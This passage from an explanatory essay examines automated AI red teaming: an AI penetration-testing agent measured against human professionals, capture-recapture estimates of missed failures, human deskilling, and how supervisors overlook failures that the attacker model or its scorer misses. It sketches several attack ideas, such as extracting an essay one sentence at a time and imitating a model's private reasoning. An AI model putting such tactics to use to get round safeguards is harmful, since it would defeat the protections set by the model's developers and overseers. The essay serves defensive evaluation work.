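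Measures of coverage can leave out kinds of failure that their designers didn't list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories its system found failures in. The system could get a perfect score while missing every harm outside those six.

### Professional hackers and AI agents

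Network security is a useful comparison because people and AI agents can be given the same broad instruction to find weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. They compared up to ten hours of work by each person with the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS. In its better configuration, ARTEMIS found nine real flaws and came second on a score combining the difficulty and severity of the findings.

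The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. An organisation that replaced all ten with ARTEMIS because it outscored nine of them would have missed most of the flaws the group found.

Both the professionals and ARTEMIS missed flaws for fairly ordinary reasons. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it reported some lesser faults on the same page and moved on. Elsewhere on the network, six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web page, but none found the same flaw on an older server, because their browsers wouldn't load its page. ARTEMIS got into the older server from the command line, where it could skip the security check that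 had stopped the browsers.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that people had found and it had missed. They gave it hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each. It found all four at least once, but found one that exposed a database only with the most detailed hint.

The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising promising weaknesses than exploiting them. This is a third explanation for a miss. Its operators had asked it to find flaws and it had the technical ability, but it didn't identify where to look. A detailed hint gives the agent part of what a human discovered, so success with a hint doesn't mean that the agent would eventually have found the flaw alone.

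The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may no longer have trouble with graphical interfaces. The study is also too small for reliable statistics. But it suggests an inexpensive check for AI red teaming. When people find a failure that the attacker model missed, the developer can give the model increasingly detailed hints and record when it succeeds. If a broad hint is enough, better instructions might fix the problem. If the model succeeds only when given almost every detail, people are still contributing something that would be hard to replace.

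### Estimating how many failures remain

A company could measure what it would lose by dropping human red teamers by comparing the failures that people and machines find in the same system. Suppose people find 60 failure types, an attacker model finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. Together they have found 180, including 30 that the attacker model missed. Both probably missed other failures, and *capture-recapture* can be used to estimate how many.

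Biologists use the method to count animals. In an example published by USENIX, a computing association, in 2015, someone catches, marks and releases 41 frogs. A week later they catch 62 frogs, six of which are marked. If the second catch is typical of the pond, about six in every 62 frogs are marked, so the 41 marked frogs imply a total of about 424.

In red teaming, the people's list can serve as the first catch and the machine's list as the second. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of failures on the two lists and *m* is the number on both, the estimated total is

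*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 150 / 30 = 300

The machine found half of the failures that people found, so the formula assumes that it found half of all failures. People and the machine found 180 between them, so about 120 remain unseen. A standard correction for small samples adds one to each of the three numbers in the formula and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 296.

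The basic method unrealistically assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. People and machines both tend to find the easy ones, so their lists will overlap more than they would if that were true. The table shows how the same counts could arise in a system with 900 failures.

| | Easy failures | Hard failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| On the people's list | 40 | 20 | 60 |
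| On the machine's list | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| On both lists | 28 | 2 | 30 |

The formula still gives 300, although the system has 900 failures and 720 of them remain unseen.

Specialisation causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If people concentrate on cultural harms while the machine looks for prompt injections, their lists will overlap very little, even if each side has found nearly everything in its own area. With five shared failures instead of 30, the estimate would rise to 1,800. The company would do better to compare people and machines within one area at a time, with the same access to the target.

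Someone also has to decide whether two findings are the same failure. Two red teamers might describe the same failure differently or use the same label for different failures. If a reviewer recognises only 20 of the 30 shared failures, the estimate rises from 300 to 450. Software engineers face the same difficulty when they use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which reviews some of this history, notes that people have to identify defects by judgement.

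Two lists are also too few for a dependable estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for software inspections. A red-teaming exercise could meet this minimum by keeping a separate list for each person and each independently trained attacker model. With more lists, it could also use versions of the method that account for some failures being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) used one of these versions to predict the total number of bugs in crowdtested software.

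Nobody appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many failures red teamers have missed in an AI model. The closest work seems to be *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a related method to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge hasn't yet appeared in its answers. Items that appear only once or twice suggest that many others haven't appeared at all. By the same reasoning, the university network probably had many flaws left, since most of the flaws the professionals found were on only one or two people's lists.

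Developers could check the method by planting faults in a test model, as researchers have done with software. The 2026 review describes two experiments in which professionals inspected documents containing 15 to 29 known defects, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the true number. Planted faults would have to resemble natural ones, which may be difficult when nobody knows what the undiscovered failures look like.

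The estimate also leaves out any failure that neither people nor machines could have found. If both had tested GPT-4o only by typing, neither would have found the voice imitation, and the overlap between their lists would have given no sign of it.

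## Whether people lose the skill when they stop attacking

Human red teamers can keep finding what an attacker model misses only if they stay good at attacking, and automation takes away most of their practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes emergencies. Emergencies take more skill than ordinary operation, but an operator who has spent years watching a machine may be no more skilled than a beginner.

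Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they develop the knowledge they need for unfamiliar situations only by doing the work and seeing the results. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to step in.

In red teaming, the hard cases might include a new kind of product that the attacker model can't yet attack, or a target on which all of the model's attacks fail. A company would give these cases to someone who used to write forty attacks a day and now mostly reads reports.

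Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. AI companies are probably in a similar position now, since many of the people who supervise attacker models have written attacks themselves. If so, supervision could work well for several years and then get worse as they are replaced by people who never learned to write attacks.

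Bainbridge offered an argument with little data, so estimates of how much skill people lose, if any, and how quickly must come from other research, most of it on pilots, doctors and programmers.

### Airline pilots without their computers

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

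The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, though only two still practised this even occasionally. When they approached the airport area this way, they left their assigned course on only one of 48 assignments. They missed 7 of 48 speed assignments, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

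The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they had to navigate without the computer, only one of the 16 avoided every serious error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway isn't in sight, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

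Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong when an altimeter failed, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they practised such failures in training did no better. The researchers suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

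These pilots were better at noticing a problem than at working out what to do about it. A red teamer out of practice might similarly notice an odd reply without knowing how to investigate it.

The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't show that anyone had got worse. They could compare their results with an earlier study, in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost a significant amount of their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations. This is better evidence of skill loss, although those pilots had stopped flying altogether, while the 747 pilots still watched a computer navigate.

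Watching may preserve some skill if people pay close attention. The 747 pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the simulator session also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But the study had only 16 pilots and didn't experimentally vary their attention, so better navigators may simply find navigation more interesting.

### Doctors who use AI on some days

Colonoscopy studies include the before-and-after measurements that the 747 study lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

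*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some dates but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

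The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of patients examined without it afterwards (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could be much smaller or larger. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was better than without it over the same period but no better than before it was introduced.

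This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The four centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the endoscopists may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

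The largest drops came at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. In a later reply to letters about the study, the researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

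In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can rely on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Patients would still be worse off on days without AI, but the endoscopists might recover quickly once they knew they had to spot growths themselves.

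A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. The researchers installed AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and followed the results from 2021 to 2023. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, with similar patients in the two kinds of room. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 endoscopists took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change there. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study "a reassuring signal".

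This evidence is only moderately reassuring, because endoscopists can learn a lot in three years of ordinary work, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The centre's endoscopists also worked both with and without AI throughout, so nobody knows how much they would have improved if the centre had never installed it.

The study also prompted a dispute about what to measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that endoscopists had found more cancers and advanced growths without AI than with it. They suggested that AI might distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers reported 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They said these numbers were small and the patients may have differed in ways the matching missed. The dispute is about performance while the AI is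 on, so it isn't evidence of deskilling. But a red team could have a similar problem if it counted successful attacks and overlooked a drop in serious ones.

The newest study was better designed to detect a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

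| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish study may have found a temporary effect, because its endoscopists were still using AI on other days. One of these colleagues, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish study.

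The two studies' results may also be closer than they seem. For the experienced Norwegians, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that means a final rate between about 23% and 31%. A fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the Norwegian result is compatible with a substantial loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such harm is. That evidence also comes from people who kept doing most of the job. The endoscopists still performed every colonoscopy themselves, while a red teamer who hands all the attacks to a machine is more like the pilots who stopped flying for four months.

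### Learning with AI from the start

The evidence that AI can keep beginners from acquiring a skill is better, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes such an experiment with software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

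The gap was widest on questions about debugging. That is worrying for red teaming, which also requires working out why a system behaves as it does. But this was one short lesson, and developers who used the library for a year might well catch up.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. In each, they randomly gave some participants an AI assistant, then removed it without warning and had everyone solve three more problems alone. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while the others solved 74%.

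Part of that gap may have come from excluding anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before giving them AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%). The third experiment used reading comprehension and found a gap of 13 points (76% against 89%).

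People who had used AI also gave up more often. They skipped 20% of the final problems in the first experiment, compared with 11% for the others, and 8% compared with 1% in the third. The difference in the second experiment was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Giving up would be a serious problem in red teaming, where an attack may fail many times before it works. But the participants' pay didn't depend on their answers and they could skip problems freely, so a professional red teamer has more reason to persist than they did.

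The effect appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards. Most adults have learned fractions, so the experiments probably measured lost warm-up and motivation more than lost knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use it, so the difference might reflect their motivation. Wu, Belem and Fu's *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who put more independent effort into logic puzzles while AI was available improved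 more. It also found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. A red teamer's results with an attacker model could likewise overstate how well they would attack without it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records had more signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. One explanation is that these competitions ban AI, so the people who qualify tend to be those who use it to add to their practice instead of replacing it. The study didn't assign anyone to use AI, so the slower improvement may reflect people who were already losing interest when they turned to it.

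### The skills a red teamer could lose

No published study appears to have measured the same red teamers' unaided skill before and after their employer automated the attacks. Predictions therefore have to be based on which skills the work requires and how much people still practice them after automation. The table covers someone who used to attack by hand and now supervises an attacker model.

| Skill | Practice from attacking by hand | Practice left for a supervisor |
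|---|---|---|
| Imagining misuse | Inventing pretexts and following up ideas that odd replies suggest | Choosing scenarios, with fewer replies to suggest new ones |
| Reading a model's behaviour | Noticing a half-hearted refusal and deciding what to try next | Little, unless the supervisor reads whole attempts, including failures |
| Judging severity | Rating every kind of reply, from harmless to serious | Plenty, but mostly on replies the scorer has flagged |
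| Designing tests | Turning a lucky discovery into a scenario others can repeat | Plenty, perhaps more than before |

Interpreting a model's behaviour seems to be the skill most at risk. Suppose a homework chatbot refuses to write an essay but offers to "improve" any sentence the pupil supplies. An experienced red teamer might see that a pupil could get the whole essay by submitting one bad sentence at a time. A supervisor who sees only that the attack failed has no behaviour to interpret. This skill is much more like the pilots' navigation and fault-finding, which held up poorly without practice, than like their steering.

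Supervisors might get better at judging severity, since they can see many more harmful replies in a week than they could produce by hand. But the scorer determines which replies they see, so they would get little practice with borderline ones that it rates as harmless. Constant exposure to harmful replies could also dull their reactions.

Designing tests may be safe for people who have already done a lot of attacking. It is harder for newcomers, who might never think of writing a scenario about sentence-by-sentence essays without having seen a chatbot comply that way. Bainbridge made the same point about classroom teaching, arguing that people who learn about a process without working on it probably won't understand much of it because they have no experience to connect it to.

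Red teamers do have more time than pilots. A pilot with a failed airspeed indicator has to act within moments, while a red teamer can usually spend a day getting back into practice, look up recent attacks and ask colleagues for ideas. Being rusty therefore does less harm to a red team, provided the skill comes back quickly and the team knows it has to start attacking by hand again.

### Old attacks on new models

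One reply to the worry about deskilling is that the skill wouldn't have stayed useful for long anyway. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, people's most successful tactic was to imitate a model's private reasoning. GPT-5.6 later resisted almost all attacks of this kind in one of OpenAI's tests, so a red teamer who had forgotten the tactic by then would have lost very little.

Attacks go out of date quickly. This is a good argument against trying to preserve people's knowledge of particular attacks, but it also means that red teamers who stop practising fall behind faster. Suppose a red teamer knows 100 useful tactics and half of them stop working each year. She can learn 50 new ones to replace them if she keeps attacking, but if she stops, she has 50 useful tactics after one year and 25 after two, even with a perfect memory.

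A newcomer would also have less to catch up on, since most of the veteran's old tactics no longer work. If tactics were all that mattered, a company could automate now and train new red teamers whenever it needed them.

The argument is weaker for more general abilities, such as guessing why a model refused or noticing that two safeguards conflict. Bainbridge recommended that training for unforeseen faults teach general strategies, because nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Such strategies might help with many generations of models. One contest participant's 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models, so at least some approaches carry over between systems of the same period, but it is unknown whether they carry over from year to year.

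Researchers could test whether red teamers lose their skill by having three groups attack a newly released model: active red teamers, people who stopped a year ago, and beginners with a few days' training. If the people who had stopped did no better than the beginners, their old skill would be of little use. If they started slowly but soon caught up with the active group, the company could rely on a short refresher.

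### Learning from the attacker model

Another reply is that people might learn more from a strong attacker model than from attacking by hand. GPT-Red's makers, for example, learned a new class of attack from it. In the morning it might take to find one successful attack by hand, a person could study fifty from an attacker model's results.

Research on learning gives this idea limited support. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last after the endoscopists stopped using it. Their detection rate was 36.3% afterward, compared with 31.9% before they used AI, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist performed each colonoscopy. Three of the seven endoscopists performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest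 benefit.

Reading a successful attack shows people what success looks like but may not teach them how to find the next one, because the transcript may leave out the failed drafts and the reasons for each change. People would probably learn more from an attacker model's output if it included these, and if they tried the scenario themselves before seeing the answer. The results for people who asked for hints and for those who worked harder at the logic puzzles both suggest this, although neither study randomly assigned people to those habits.

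The effect could also depend on the person. On Codeforces, the elite users with more signs of AI use kept improving at about the usual rate, and a company's best red teamers might also keep improving. Others might mostly learn to approve whatever the attacker model sends them.

### A test that would detect deskilling

To find out whether automation deskills red teamers, an employer would have to test them regularly without the attacker model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that datasets from everyday use of AI tools may contain millions of observations but no measure of what people have learned. Logs of a red teamer's work with an attacker model would also lack that measure. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and red teams could do the same.

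The first test should come before automation, since the study of 747 pilots shows that a poor result is hard to interpret without a baseline. The employer would then randomly assign some people to supervise the attacker model and others to keep attacking by hand. Every few months, both groups would attack a model neither had seen before, with the same access and time limit.

The comparison group is essential because the models keep changing. Suppose both groups break 50% of scenarios in the first test. A year later they face a better-defended model, and the people who attack by hand break 35% while the supervisors break 25%. The estimated effect of supervising is

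(25 − 50) − (35 − 50) = −10 percentage points

Without the comparison group, the employer would blame automation for the whole 25-point drop, even though better defences caused 15 points of it. If the new model were easier to attack, a loss of skill might not show up at all.

The tests should cover all four skills, because a person could keep breaking scenarios with a few familiar tricks while getting worse at everything else. The employer could plant a problem unrelated to the assigned goal and record who notices it. It could also compare each person's severity ratings with an outside panel's, and ask people to design a test for an unfamiliar product. Judges shouldn't know which group each person is in.

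The employer could distinguish a lost skill from a changed habit by letting everyone attack by hand for a week and then testing them again. If the supervisors caught up, they had probably just been out of practice. The retest would also help settle whether the Polish and Norwegian results differ because one group of endoscopists was still using AI and the other had stopped.

Beginners need a separate trial, since they have no earlier skill to lose. One group would spend its first months attacking by hand, and the other would work with an attacker model from the start. Both groups would then take the same tests unaided.

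Most companies' red teams are probably too small to run either trial alone. If the standard deviation of people's score changes is 15 percentage points, a study needs about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual significance level. With ten people in each group, the difference would have to be about 19 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. Several companies could pool their red teamers, or a contest organiser could recruit regular participants.

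Researchers would also have to keep testing people who left their jobs during the study. If supervisors who felt their skills slipping were more likely to quit, those who stayed would score higher than the group as a whole.

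## Whether supervisors notice what the attacker model missed

A red teamer who has kept all her skill can still overlook a failure because she isn't looking for one or trusts the scorer too much. Once an attacker model writes the attacks, her job becomes *supervisory control*, in which a machine does the task and a person monitors it, stepping in when it fails.

Suppose she supervises an overnight campaign against the homework chatbot. In the morning, a dashboard shows 10,240 attempts and 240 successes, a 2.3% success rate. She can open any transcript, and the software lists the most harmful ones first. The scorer judged that the other 10,000 attacks failed. If it misjudged some of them, they look the same as the rest until somebody reads them.

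The dashboard doesn't show attacks that the attacker model never generated. If the model never generated requests for an essay one sentence at a time, the supervisor has no transcript of that attack to read and would have to think of it herself.

### False alarms and silent failures

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alarm, despite available evidence to the contrary. A supervisor makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong output, for example by reporting a harmless reply as a successful attack because the scorer flagged it. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by leaving a transcript unopened because the scorer didn't flag the finished essay in it.

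False alarms are much more likely to be noticed than missed attacks. An engineer will probably try to reproduce a reported attack before fixing it, and may see that the chatbot only supplied a reading list. The false alarm wastes an afternoon or, at worst, makes the chatbot refuse to recommend books. Nobody tries to reproduce an attack that the scorer passed, so that mistake can last until a pupil finds the same weakness. The supervisor therefore often sees the scorer flag too much but rarely sees it miss an attack. Over time, she could become sceptical of flagged transcripts while still trusting the passed ones.

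*Automation complacency* means checking a machine less because it has usually been reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A supervisor who also writes scenarios and reports is in that position. Some of the neglect is sensible, because if the scorer is correct on 99.8% of the transcripts it passes, she will usually find nothing by reading them, and she has 240 flagged attacks to deal with.

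People can very quickly stop checking AI output carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in another third, and had a hidden defect that passed the check in the rest. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had usable results. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed.

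A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Eleven cases are very few, and participants did different tasks at different points in the session, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If red-team supervisors behave the same way, finding a scoring error will do little to help them catch errors in transcripts they read later.

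The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their hidden defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. The advanced programmers could presumably have understood the code containing the 43% they missed if they had looked harder. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

### Losing track of the campaign

A supervisor may also lose track of what the machine is doing. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised area, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People's level of control over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working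 things out to passively receiving the results.

A red teamer who writes attacks by hand knows which ideas she tried and why she dropped them. If an attacker model's overnight success rate falls from 2.3% to 0.5%, the chatbot may have improved, the attacker model may have settled on a tactic that no longer works, or the scorer may have broken. Someone who had spent the week attacking the chatbot would have a good idea which explanation was right, but a supervisor who had watched only the success rate would have to investigate from scratch.

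A 2014 meta-analysis looked for this trade-off across 18 experiments, each comparing more and less automated versions of a task. The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
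| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked and worsened it when it failed, much as Bainbridge had predicted. The trade-off was steeper in experiments that went from automating the analysis of information to automating the choice of what to do. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. An attacker model chooses which attacks to make, so it is the riskier kind of automation.

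The failures in these experiments were complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. An attacker model that overlooks a failure type still finishes on time and produces a normal-looking success rate. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about how a company would cope with going back to manual attacks than about whether a supervisor would notice what the model missed. In addition, the participants in most of the experiments were students.

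Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict. A red team whose attacker model, target and scorer all change every few months may well be complex in this sense. The experiments are still a reason to expect some loss, but a company can't use the correlations to predict how large it will be.

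### Rare failures

Attention also fades when people monitor something for a long time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report the occasional jump of two steps instead of one. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. It might be milder for reviewers reading transcripts, which are more varied than a clock hand's movements, and those who set their own hours can stop when they get tired.

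Breaks don't help with misses caused by rarity. In the *low-prevalence effect*, which Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005, people become more likely to miss a target when targets seldom appear. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The usual explanation, given by Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. They therefore raise fewer false alarms but also detect fewer targets.

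The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may account for some of the gap. But experience doesn't seem to remove the effect, since *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found it among expert mammographers doing their normal clinical work.

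These studies all used images, but red teamers mostly read text. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) used a task closer to what red teamers do. Participants did simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, when each participant received only three.

Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a "prevalence paradox". As automatic filters remove more attacks, people become worse at catching the ones that remain. The same could happen when a company improves its scorer. Suppose a scorer passes 10,000 transcripts, 200 of them wrongly. A reviewer who reads them all and catches 92% of the mistakes misses 16. If the company cuts the mistakes to 20 and their rarity lowers her detection rate to 27%, she still misses about 15, so a tenfold cut in mistakes leaves almost as many undiscovered. These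 detection rates come from the game, so the example shows only that the paradox could matter, not that it would be this strong.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect when a category's boundaries are unclear. In *prevalence-induced concept change*, people broaden a category as clear examples of it become scarce. A reviewer who rarely sees a finished essay might start to count a detailed outline as one, which would produce false alarms more than misses. Nobody seems to have established which effect is stronger when people judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

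### What a sample of 500 can find

Few companies would pay someone to read all 10,000 transcripts. Suppose the scorer has passed 20 of them wrongly and the reviewer reads 500 at random. On average she will come across one of the 20. Each has a 5% chance of being in her sample, and if she recognises 70% of the mistakes she reads, each has a 3.5% chance of being caught. Her chance of catching at least one is

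1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.7)^20 ≈ 0.51

so she has about an even chance of finding nothing at all. The table shows how this depends on her attention.

| Mistakes she recognises when she reads them | Chance of catching at least one in 500 | Transcripts to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | about 1,400 |
| 70% | 51% | about 2,000 |
| 27% | 24% | about 5,200 |

At three minutes per transcript, reading 500 transcripts takes 25 hours and reading 5,200 takes 260 hours. Even a reviewer who catches every mistake in the transcripts they read has a 36% chance of finding none in 500, so a company can't fix the problem entirely by hiring more careful reviewers.

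A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the scorer works. If the reviewer detects 70% of the errors in her sample, she would have a 5% chance of finding none even if the scorer had wrongly passed 84 transcripts. She can't confidently rule out any number of errors below 84, which is more than four times the true number.

Catching one mistake helps much more if the mistakes share a cause. If the scorer passed all 20 essays because it treats dialogue as fiction, one example could lead the reviewer to the other 19. If each mistake has a different cause, fixing one doesn't help her find the rest. The calculation leaves out attacks that the attacker model never tried.

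### Reviewing finished work

Much of the research on automation concerns cockpits and control rooms, where people have to react while something is going wrong. Red-team reviewers mostly work after the attacks have finished. They can reread a transcript, run the attack again or ask a colleague, and a failure they miss at first does no harm if they find it before release. The slow decisions that Endsley and Kiris measured would therefore matter much less to them than to pilots.

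More time might also prevent some misses of rare targets. In some laboratory tasks, people press the wrong key out of haste, and they catch many of these mistakes when they can correct their last answer. But in other experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs improved detection of rare targets. Extra time probably helps a reviewer who has made a slip more than one who doesn't expect to find anything.

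Reviewing runs offline does not remove misplaced trust either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an AI agent that uses a web browser, run at a large technology company. In the second, 12 participants judged answers from finished runs and could open the agent's full record. They recognised wrong answers as wrong between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on how the software summarised the run.

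Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. Participants did worst with a flowchart of those steps and best with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. In the third study, the researchers tested a new display based on the list. It helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. People who missed an error were also more confident than before that the agent was right.

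Errors were common in the second study, where two-thirds of the answers were wrong. A red-team reviewer who sees one mistake in every 500 transcripts would presumably be worse at catching them. She might also see the scorer's explanation beside each transcript, such as a note that the chatbot gave only general advice. A fluent explanation could reassure her, as the agent's reasonable steps reassured the participants.

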